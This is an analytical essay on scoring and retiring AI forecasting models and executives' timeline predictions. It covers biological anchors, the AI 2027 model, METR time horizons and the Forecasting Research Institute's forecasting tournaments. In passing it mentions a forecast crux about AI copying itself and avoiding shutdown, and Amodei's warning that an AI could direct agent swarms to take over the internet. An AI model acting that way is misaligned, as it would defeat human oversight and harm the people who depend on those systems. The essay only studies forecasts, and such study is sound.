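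The second prediction was about HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It then predicted GPT-4's pass rate on each group from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. The report shows that the prediction for the third-easiest group was accurate. OpenAI said its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

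OpenAI published these predictions together with the results, so outsiders must rely on its account of when it made them. The predictions were also easier to make than a forecast of when AI will do a researcher's job, because OpenAI knew how much computing power it would use and was predicting one model's performance on narrow tests. OpenAI acknowledges in the report that some abilities remain hard to predict. Still, the report gives a method and numerical outcomes, which Amodei's and Altman's remarks lack.

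### Reasons not to publish a record

A forecast can reveal what a company is building and how well the work is going. OpenAI says that it will keep reporting its progress on automated research while "balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information". But a company can keep a forecast private until its deadline and still prove that it made the forecast beforehand. It publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document, and releases the document after the deadline. Any change to the document would produce a different code, so readers can confirm that the company didn't rewrite the forecast. The company would also have to announce in advance how many forecasts it had registered and when it would release them all. Otherwise, it could register twenty and release only the five that came true.

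Securities law is another reason for caution. Investors who lose money may sue over statements that turned out to be wrong. A 1995 US law protects many forward-looking statements if a listed company attaches meaningful warnings, but not those made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on October 26, 2026, and had gone public by December, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, while OpenAI was expected to follow in 2027. When Anthropic announced its confidential draft filing, it cited the securities rule that covered the announcement and said it was not offering to sell shares.

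The law may also encourage vagueness. Anthropic's prospectus says its models produce "a large and growing share of our code", although the company had published a figure of more than 80% in June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Yet the company was willing to disclose a great deal in the same filing, including possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Legal caution is a good reason to say little around a share offering, but a weaker reason for a listed company not to grade forecasts it has already made in public. Lawyers may still worry that a list of missed forecasts would help someone suing the company.

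A company may also fear that publishing its misses would make it look worse than rivals that publish nothing. This would matter less if all companies had to publish their records at the same time. OpenAI already argues that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards AI that builds better AI. Lawmakers could extend such a rule to forecasts by requiring each company to predict what it will report next year and later compare the prediction with the result. Companies may still be reluctant, because a detailed forecast could show rivals how close a company is to this kind of automated improvement. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves such improvement.

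### Ledgers kept by outsiders

Outsiders have started keeping records of the companies' predictions, but their samples are small. By August 15, 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger listed 12 forecasts. Five had settled, one as a hit and four as misses. Three of the misses were the statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk, and the fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists. The hit was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the Olympiad. Three settled forecasts are too few to tell us much about the company executives' accuracy. A forecaster who is right half the time would still get at most one hit in five about 19% of the time.

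The Ledger also selects what it calls the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be bold and so more likely to fail than ordinary ones. Predictions that something will happen soon are also the first to come due. The open entries include a forecast by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, that AGI is five to ten years away, and a 2024 forecast by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that human-level AI is about a decade away. Even if both are right, they won't count toward the hit rate for years.

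The Ledger keeps archived copies of its evidence and a dated history of changes to each entry. For at least some verdicts, it also has two AI models check the result separately. One of them is Grok, which would be a poor choice for checking Musk's forecasts because his company makes it.

The AI Prophecy Index is larger, with 56 predictions, but they all come from Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ajeya Cotra, three researchers who don't run AI companies. AI helps write the assessments, and the site includes advice to check the linked sources before relying on an assessment. The assessment of Aschenbrenner's prediction of $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026 needs such a check. The Index marks the prediction as confirmed because Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses together bring in more than $270 billion a year, but that total includes ordinary storage and computing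 unrelated to AI. Jamie Harris's review, which counted only AI revenue, put the total well below $100 billion.

Some of the Index's other entries are easier to grade. Cotra gave about an 80% chance that AI would play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of 2026. In January, her median forecast for the longest time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year was 24 hours, and in March she raised it to more than 100 hours. The Index records both numbers, so graders can score both the original forecast and the revision.

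Newer statements by executives will be harder to grade. In September 2026 Amodei warned that in six to twelve months an AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to take over the whole internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The warning is about what AI could do, so if no such attack happens by the September 2027 deadline, graders will still have to decide whether one was possible.

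## When are failing AI forecasting models dropped?

AI forecasting models are seldom dropped as clearly as forecasts in other fields. The US National Weather Service gave a date for shutting down its NAM weather model, and CDC stopped posting forecasts of COVID-19 cases. Authors of AI forecasting models tend to change an input, publish new dates or move to another method, and readers have to work out what happened to the old model. Failure is also harder to identify, because the best-known models forecast events that may be years away. Until then, readers can check only a model's assumptions and any smaller forecasts that can be scored sooner.

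### From brains to dates

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, posted *Draft report on AI timelines*, which forecast when "transformative AI" would become affordable. She meant an AI model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She warned readers that the report might contain errors.

Her model is known as "biological anchors" because it uses the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train such AI. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* sets out the six versions of this estimate and the weight Cotra gave to each:

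| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-like network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
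| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

"Horizon" here means how much experience the AI needs before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it, and it is different from METR's time horizon. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six estimates are much too low.

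She projected three trends to convert operations into dates. After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years. Better algorithms halve the number of operations needed every two to three years, up to a cap that depends on the anchor.

For the medium-horizon anchor, assume that the largest run in 2025 uses 10²⁶ operations. Changes in spending and prices together make the largest affordable run about 1.87 times bigger each year. Cotra assumed that this anchor's requirement halves every two years from 2020, up to a 1,000-fold reduction, so it reaches its floor of 3 × 10³¹ operations in 2040. The largest affordable run reaches that floor in 2045.

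The full model does this for every anchor and combines the results. It gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

### The input that failed

Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, draws on John Crox's comparison of the inputs to Cotra's Bio Anchors model with data collected by Epoch AI. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centers. She didn't account for training runs getting longer. Her big error was on algorithmic progress, where she assumed gains of about 30% a year and the measured figure was about 200%.

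Together these inputs determine the growth of "effective computation", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published a successor to her model in 2023, expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She lowered this figure because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined task than on something as broad as transformative AI. But even the unadjusted 68% would have been far too low. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching the 2012 system was an easy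 one. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

The 200% figure is also an estimate. If the companies with the most computing power also have the best algorithms, researchers may credit hardware with some of the gains from algorithms, and the true figure would be higher. It would be lower if companies with less computing power have the better algorithms.

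Crox reran Davidson's model with the measured inputs and got AGI in 2030. Astral Codex Ten concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. This is doubtful because Cotra also capped total algorithmic progress. In the medium-horizon example, if algorithms become three times as efficient every year from 2020, they reach the cap, a 1,000-fold reduction in required compute, in 2026. An affordable training run still doesn't meet the reduced requirement until 2045, so the forecast date doesn't change. It moves to 2033 only if the cap is also removed. The example is simplified, but it suggests that Cotra's cap mattered as much as her annual rate.

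The 2030 date is also a forecast rather than a result. Astral Codex Ten says that it fits the current mood among forecasters, who could be wrong. Nobody can yet check the least certain part of the model, the number of operations that transformative AI will need. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* describes Cotra and her critic Eliezer Yudkowsky as disagreeing about whether her kind of estimate works at all under so much uncertainty. It discusses Fermi estimates, which multiply several rough guesses and usually come within a factor of ten of the truth. Cotra's anchors, by comparison, differ from one another by a factor of up to 10¹³.

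The defense is that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the dates. The result therefore doesn't depend on the strangest anchors, though the most plausible one could still be wrong. Users can also get very different dates from the same model by changing its inputs. One forecaster recalls putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of around 2030.

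### Revised, then left behind

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She gave several reasons. She now thought that an AI able to automate most AI research would be transformative enough, even if it could not do most other remote work, and that such an AI might need only short-horizon training. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

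The list did not include faster algorithmic progress, though she did expect more investment and automation to speed up research. A reader of *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested a doubling every year. Evidence against this assumption, the model's worst input, was therefore starting to appear by 2022.

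By 2026 Cotra was working at METR and basing forecasts on its time horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), which explains why she raised her January forecast so soon, does not mention biological anchors. She doesn't appear to have withdrawn the 2020 model, but she revised its conclusions and then used a different method, at least for short-range forecasts.

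### The model behind *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* came with a model that forecast when AI would match the best human programmers while working faster and more cheaply. One version projected the growth of METR's time horizons until they were long enough for such a "superhuman coder". The other estimated when AI would master a benchmark of research tasks, then added time for the skills that the benchmark doesn't cover. Their median forecasts were 2027 and 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, put his own median at 2030, partly because he thought the model might rest on confused reasoning or leave something out.

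In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. One objection was to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5, and the whole infinite series adds up to

5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in just over four years, whether it starts at one second or one hour. A forecast based on this curve depends far more on the assumed 10% than on what AI systems can do today.

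One reason to expect doublings to get faster at some point is that people can usually divide a month-long software project into parts that several of them work on at once, but can't do this with an hour of debugging. As Planned Obsolescence argues, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of almost any length. A modeller can't tell from this argument when doublings will start to get faster or by how much.

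Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections. The group replaced the model on December 31, according to the AI Futures Project's list of posts. The new model forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project says the model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective computation this would take. Its structure resembles that of Cotra's model, which used comparisons with brains instead of time horizons.

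A reader commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that the median moved from 2027 to 2031 because of lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. If that is right, the group changed an assumption about research speed, which METR's horizons don't measure directly.

The group doesn't appear to have tested the new model on results that the old one had missed. It could have given both models only the data available in April 2025 and compared their forecasts for the rest of the year, though even that test would be weak because the new model's developers already knew what had happened. The old model hadn't clearly failed on time horizons, since by the group's own grading, actual time horizons had kept up with one of the model's typical fast trajectories. The group seems to have replaced the old model because of its structure and assumptions, which is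 a legitimate reason but leaves the new model without a track record.

The dates have since moved again. A commenter on *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) places the group's dates between its original ones and those of December. In its second-quarter update, the AI Futures Project reports slightly shorter timelines, further changes to the model and somewhat more confidence. Frequent updates keep a forecast current, but each version is replaced too soon to build up a track record unless somebody keeps scoring it. A METR researcher has published a simplified version of the model, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). That version could serve as a baseline, since the more complicated model ought to forecast better.

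### Two speeds for one trend

METR's first report on time horizons, in 2025, found that they had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR later estimated 89 days for the period since 2024. Here is how a 207-day doubling, close to the original estimate, compares with the faster one:

| Starting point | Time elapsed | 207-day doubling | 89-day doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
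| 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025) | 346 days | about 190 minutes | about 890 minutes | 719 minutes |
| About 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | about 76 days | 6.5 hours | 9 hours | about 12 hours |

Both rows end with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In the first row, the slower trend is too low by a factor of almost four, while the faster one is about 24% too high. Planned Obsolescence gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and 190 minutes is well below that range.

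The faster trend did better in the first row, but it was bound to do well because METR estimated the 89 days in January 2026, using models released during most of the 346 days. The second row is a fairer test because it starts from the longest horizon METR had measured by then. Both forecasts were too low, but both fall inside the confidence interval, so this one result doesn't show which rate is better.

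METR also revised its collection of tasks in January. It says most of the old tasks took people eight hours or less, so it needed longer ones as AI improved. Costa's comparison of the two versions suggests that the revision alone could make horizons appear to grow faster. The new collection still has only 19 tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

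### A curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a different curve to METR's data. They used the 15 models that had been the best of their time, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and the formula

h(t) = γ × σ(δ₁t + δ₂), where σ(x) = eˣ ÷ (1 + eˣ).

Here h is the time horizon, t is the release date, and the other three letters are numbers estimated from the data. The S-shaped curve rises almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its inflection point, and then levels off towards γ. METR had also tried an S-curve and put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper.

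Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. They warn that the two are not directly comparable, because METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. Squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the latest models. For example, missing a 200-minute horizon by 5% counts as much as forecasting 11 minutes for a model whose horizon was one minute, because both forecasts are off by 10 minutes. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues scored it on the same 15 models they used to fit it.

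The next result appeared to exceed the S-curve's maximum. At the curve's inflection point in June 2025, σ is one-half, so the horizon can never exceed twice its level in that month. The longest horizon METR had measured by January 2026 was about five hours, so the maximum must be less than ten. Opus 4.6, released four days before the date on the paper, reached about 12 hours. Its confidence interval is wide, so this doesn't conclusively refute the S-curve, but all three of METR's later figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, though unreliable, were also above ten hours.

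Ge and colleagues also describe a second model, in which the horizon depends on a base system's ability multiplied by a term for its skill at step-by-step reasoning. Each follows its own S-curve, with an inflection point in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. This version therefore allowed for rapid growth well into 2026 and is harder to reject. They say they wanted only to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to produce a rigorous forecast of their own. They did show this, since an analyst with 15 data points can choose among curves that fit the past similarly but give enormously different forecasts for the next two years.

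### Repair and refitting

Cotra's correction to the 2020 price of computation is a good example of a repair. She identified the faulty number, broke the error into three factors (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5) and left the rest of the price trend alone. Anyone can check the correction without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. She also lowered the bar for "transformative". That may be sensible, but it means her dates of 2050 and 2040 refer to somewhat different events, so the ten years between them are not purely a correction.

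Refitting becomes a problem when a modeller can accommodate any missed forecast by changing a number that nothing else constrains. Someone who believes in exponential growth can shorten the doubling time whenever AI progress speeds up and lengthen it whenever progress slows down. Someone who expects a plateau can add another S-curve for each breakthrough. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered S-curves keeps growing rapidly until the last one levels off, so continued growth never rules out a later plateau. Both people can always find a curve that fits the existing data, but neither has a forecast until they fix the curve's parameters and wait for new data.

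The way a model's purpose is described can also make its failure harder to show. Cold Takes, a blog that explained Cotra's model to a wider audience, says the model is not "pinpointing" the most likely year. This is fair, since the forecast is a wide distribution, but it means a critic can't count a wrong year against the model. The 90% point of the distribution is later than 2100, so even a century without transformative AI would hardly refute the model.

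### Rules that a modeller could state in advance

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that planners set triggers for reassessing their assumptions. If AI systems substantially automated more than half of AI research, for example, planners should revise their slower scenarios. Fast scenarios need triggers as well, and these have to be dates, because the evidence against a fast scenario is that nothing happens. Here are four rules for retiring a model that cover both cases:

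1. Every six months, the modeller publishes 80% intervals for quantities that outsiders will measure within two years, such as time horizons and the growth of computing power. At each check, the modeller scores the forecasts against a baseline, the trend of the previous two years continued. The modeller retires the model if its average error after four checks is larger than the baseline's.

2. The modeller also retires it if three of four results for the same quantity fall outside their intervals. A calibrated model would fail this way only 2.7% of the time if the results were independent. A limit of two misses would wrongly retire it 18% of the time.

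3. The modeller retires it if the main event hasn't happened by the date to which the model gave a 90% probability.

4. A new version starts with an empty record. The old one keeps its misses, and the modeller runs both in parallel until the new one has faced four checks of its own.

Results about AI are rarely independent, so the true rate of wrongful retirement would be higher than 2.7%. This is another reason not to use the stricter limit.

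The first rule would have helped most with biological anchors. Continuing the image-recognition trend of 68% a year would have come closer to the measured 200% than Cotra's 30%. The fourth check would have fallen in September 2022, when newer estimates already suggested a doubling every year. That would have been a reason to replace the algorithmic input, though not necessarily the whole model, since the spending and price inputs were doing well. The second rule couldn't have been used, because Cotra gave key inputs as single values. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, had criticized this for making the model overconfident. The third rule would have no effect this century.

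None of the rules would have retired the *AI 2027* model by December 2025, when it was less than nine months old and had done well on its main measurable forecast. Its authors were free to replace it sooner, but under the fourth rule they would still be publishing the old model's prediction for each new METR result, so readers could see whether the replacement was an improvement.

By February 2026 the seven-month trend had one bad miss, too few to trigger the second rule. A forecaster who waited for four checks would have kept using a trend that was already wrong by a factor of almost four, so the rules are slow to catch a sudden change. A fair baseline for the first rule would have been the faster recent trend as it stood in early 2025, not the 89-day rate that METR calculated afterwards. By the time four half-yearly results are in, METR may no longer be able to measure the best models,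 as its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest. The modeller would then have to retire time horizons as a forecast target, much as CDC did with COVID-19 cases, before the rules could settle whether to drop the trend.

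## Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust about distant forecasts?

Nobody can check a forecast about 2040 until then, so people judge forecasters by their accuracy so far. On this reasoning, someone who closely predicted benchmark scores a year ahead also deserves trust about what AI will be doing in fifteen years.

Trusting a forecaster's distant forecasts because of good short-run scores assumes that the scores came from skill, which takes hundreds of independent questions to establish. It also assumes that the same skill works at long range. A forecaster can do well on next year's scores by extending recent trends, but a forecast for 2040 depends more on whether those trends last. Finally, it assumes that the near-term results are relevant to the distant question. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who then expected AGI around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away.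 It attributes much of their disagreement to different views of how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI, not of how fast scores will rise. If two such forecasters correctly predict the same scores, we still don't know whose date for AGI to use.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the same difficulty for forecasts of human extinction, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

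### A direct test

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could test the argument because the same people forecast both near and distant events. Experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the distant ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, barely moved either side.

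Once 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored participants' accuracy in standard deviations and compared it with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI also sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates. Keeping only the most accurate participants would have left the estimates for 2100 much the same.

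The test could easily have missed a real relationship, because 38 questions give a noisy measure of skill. Noise shrinks a correlation:

expected correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences in skill. If the true correlation is 0.25 and the reliability is 0.3, the expected observed correlation is 0.14. With 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so FRI would fail to detect this relationship more than half the time.

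The risk estimates are also noisy. A reader of FRI's announcement pointed to a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. An FRI employee replied that the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, because they were more used to probabilities or had thought about the risks before.

A larger set of questions would reduce the noise, but FRI could still only compare short-run accuracy with long-run beliefs, because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. Even a strong correlation would have shown only that good short-run forecasters tend to share an opinion about the distant future.

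The experts' better results on the four AI questions may not support their greater worry about AI. They overestimated progress in climate technology, which suggests that they may expect fast change in general, and that this expectation happened to match AI progress between 2022 and 2025.

In the AI Digest's survey for 2025, too, respondents who expected human-level machines sooner did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later, so the year's results were compatible with both views. The early group averaged −0.014 and the late group +0.059, while individual scores ran from about −6 to 2.

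FRI plans to repeat its comparison with the questions that resolve in 2030 and 2050. It can then test whether accuracy over two years predicts accuracy over eight or 28 years. Those periods are closer to what people want to know about, but still end well short of 2100.

### Old forecasts with distant dates

Researchers can also study long-range forecasts by finding old ones. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after the date of their prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions resembled both those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed.

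Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, wrote in 2016 that the result of the comparison with non-experts came from a spreadsheet error, and that Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Her correction removes their evidence that experts know no more than anyone else, but it doesn't show that experts know more.

Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction of its date is either wrong or still open, so the collection can contain failures but no successes. People who expect AI soon may also be more likely to publish a date, which would make public predictions a biased sample of researchers' views.

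Some forecasts of other technologies have been accurate. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had considered very likely in 1967 to appear by 2000. Reviewers judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, but that about 80% of those in computers and communications had. Kahn and Wiener were therefore overconfident overall but fairly accurate in one field. However, there is no baseline to compare the 80% with, as is also true of the State of AI Report's hit rate.

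In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasts were mostly too vague to judge, rarely came with probabilities, and usually had no baseline for comparison. Researchers who grade only the clear ones may get an unrepresentative sample, since forecasters who write precisely may also think more carefully.

The most useful evidence on the link between short- and long-range accuracy comes from politics. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no short-range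 advantage. This is some evidence that a short-range advantage on a topic is a good sign for longer forecasts on it. But the finding may not apply to AI, which changes quickly, because the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly.

### Dates that move

While a distant forecast waits for its outcome, forecasters revise it. AI Impacts has run four surveys of AI researchers that ask when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the dates by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance:

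| Survey taken | 50% chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts published the last of these in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. It invited people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and it analyzed 1,580 responses. Its researchers think the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to.

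The questions have stayed nearly the same since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so new wording is unlikely to explain the shift. But wording matters a great deal within each survey. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when every *occupation* could be fully automated, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. The researchers say it is unclear why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the date for occupations has also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023.

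Metaculus' recent dates have moved the other way. In October 2025, its forecasters expected the first "weakly general" AI system, which has to pass four specified tests, to arrive on October 17, 2027. By July 26, 2026, the date on Metaculus' list of AGI questions had moved back about ten months, to August 23, 2028.

The second forecast may turn out to be less accurate than the first. The first date will have been closer if a system qualifies in late 2027, and the second if one qualifies in 2029. Until the question resolves, a revision shows at most that opinion has changed.

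Suppose a forecaster believes that in any year there is a 30% chance of a qualifying system appearing, if none has appeared already. The chance of still having none after t years is 0.7ᵗ, which falls to one-half after

t = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.7 ≈ 1.9 years.

In October 2025 this person's median is September 2027. If no system has qualified by late July 2026, the forecaster's median becomes early July 2028 under the same belief. It has moved by about nine months, almost as far as Metaculus' did, though the forecaster has learned nothing else about AI.

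The probability of an event by a fixed deadline is easier to interpret. If a forecaster gives 40% to an event by 2040 and thinks next year's figure will be either 60% or 30%, the chance of 60% has to be one in three. Otherwise next year's expected figure would differ from today's, and the forecaster should change today's. Someone who is sure their probability will go up next year should therefore raise it now.

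The dates forecast in the AI Impacts surveys have moved earlier with every new edition. Researchers may keep reacting too little to news, or the news may have repeatedly been surprising. It is hard to tell which from the surveys because they compare different samples of researchers and don't follow individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which has begun to repeat its questions, is better for this purpose.

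Some of these distant forecasts allow an early check. In 2023, researchers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. If it doesn't arrive, their Brier score for that deadline will be 0.01, while someone who thought the idea absurd and said 0% will score 0. A gap that small is almost no evidence of who is right about 2047.

### Questions chosen to separate rival views

The experts consulted for Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2020 research agenda ranked validating partly unresolved forecasts among the field's top priorities. One approach is to look for a question that resolves soon and on which people with different long-range views disagree. Forecasters call such a question a "crux" if its answer would change what they believe about the distant event.

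In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes a 2023 project that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their forecasts of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

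FRI illustrates an informative crux with a worried participant whose forecast starts at 25%. This person thinks the crux has a 20% chance of resolving Yes. A Yes would lower their forecast to 6.2%, and a No would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two forecasts average 25%, as they should.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI expected the answer to narrow the disagreement between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities did not look like strong cruxes. If the participants were right about what would change their minds, most benchmark results will do little to settle the argument about 2100.

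Their views of the longer future help explain this. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in almost all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the skeptics. They also gave different weight to long chains of theoretical argument, which no forecast question for 2030 can test directly.

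An invented pair shows what a crux can establish. Ida starts with a 20% chance of catastrophe and Jan with 1%:

| Forecaster | Chance the crux resolves Yes | Forecast of catastrophe if Yes | If No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 50% | 26% | 14% |
| Jan | 10% | 4.6% | 0.6% |

If the answer is Yes, both become more worried and the gap between them grows from 19 points to 21.4. A reader who had trusted them equally would still have reason to favor Ida's account of the next few years by five to one, because she gave Yes five times the probability that Jan did. If the answer is No, the odds favor Jan's account, but only by 1.8 to one (90% to 50%).

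How much either result should affect our trust in forecasts for 2100 depends on how closely the two questions are linked. Ida might understand AI evaluations very well and still be wrong about whether society can contain a dangerous system. FRI leaves open how much to trust whichever group does better on the 2030 questions.

### Predicting other people's answers

Researchers can also score people immediately by asking them to predict other participants' answers, which rewards effort on questions that may not resolve for decades. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) paid bonuses to people who did this well and also wrote persuasive explanations. FRI reports that people who predict others' answers accurately also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether this holds for long-range questions.

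Suppose Helen thinks there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe and expects the group's median to be 3%. If FRI scores her on how close she comes to the median, her best answer is 3%, whatever she believes about the catastrophe. If the median is 3%, she gets an excellent score even if the whole group has badly underestimated the danger. The score measures how well she predicts the group's answers, which is useful for spotting careless participants. But the median is a good substitute for the outcome only if the group is well informed.

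In the tournament, people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. This might mean that the more perceptive forecasters see less danger. It might also be because people often start from their own opinion when they guess what others think, which makes the task easier for anyone close to the typical view.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) describes a similar exercise in a survey about computers that might have experiences of their own. Participants predicted how their expertise group would answer two questions, and the researchers tested whether the accuracy of these predictions correlated with about 50 other responses. Only four correlations were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 2.5 on average, and if the tests were independent, it would produce four or more nearly a quarter of the time.

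Participants who were better at predicting their colleagues tended to expect faster growth once digital minds exist. The researchers think this pattern may be real, but they caution that skill at predicting colleagues may reveal less about whether someone's own views on digital minds are accurate. Each person's score is based on only two questions, so the survey is too small to identify reliably who was good at predicting colleagues.
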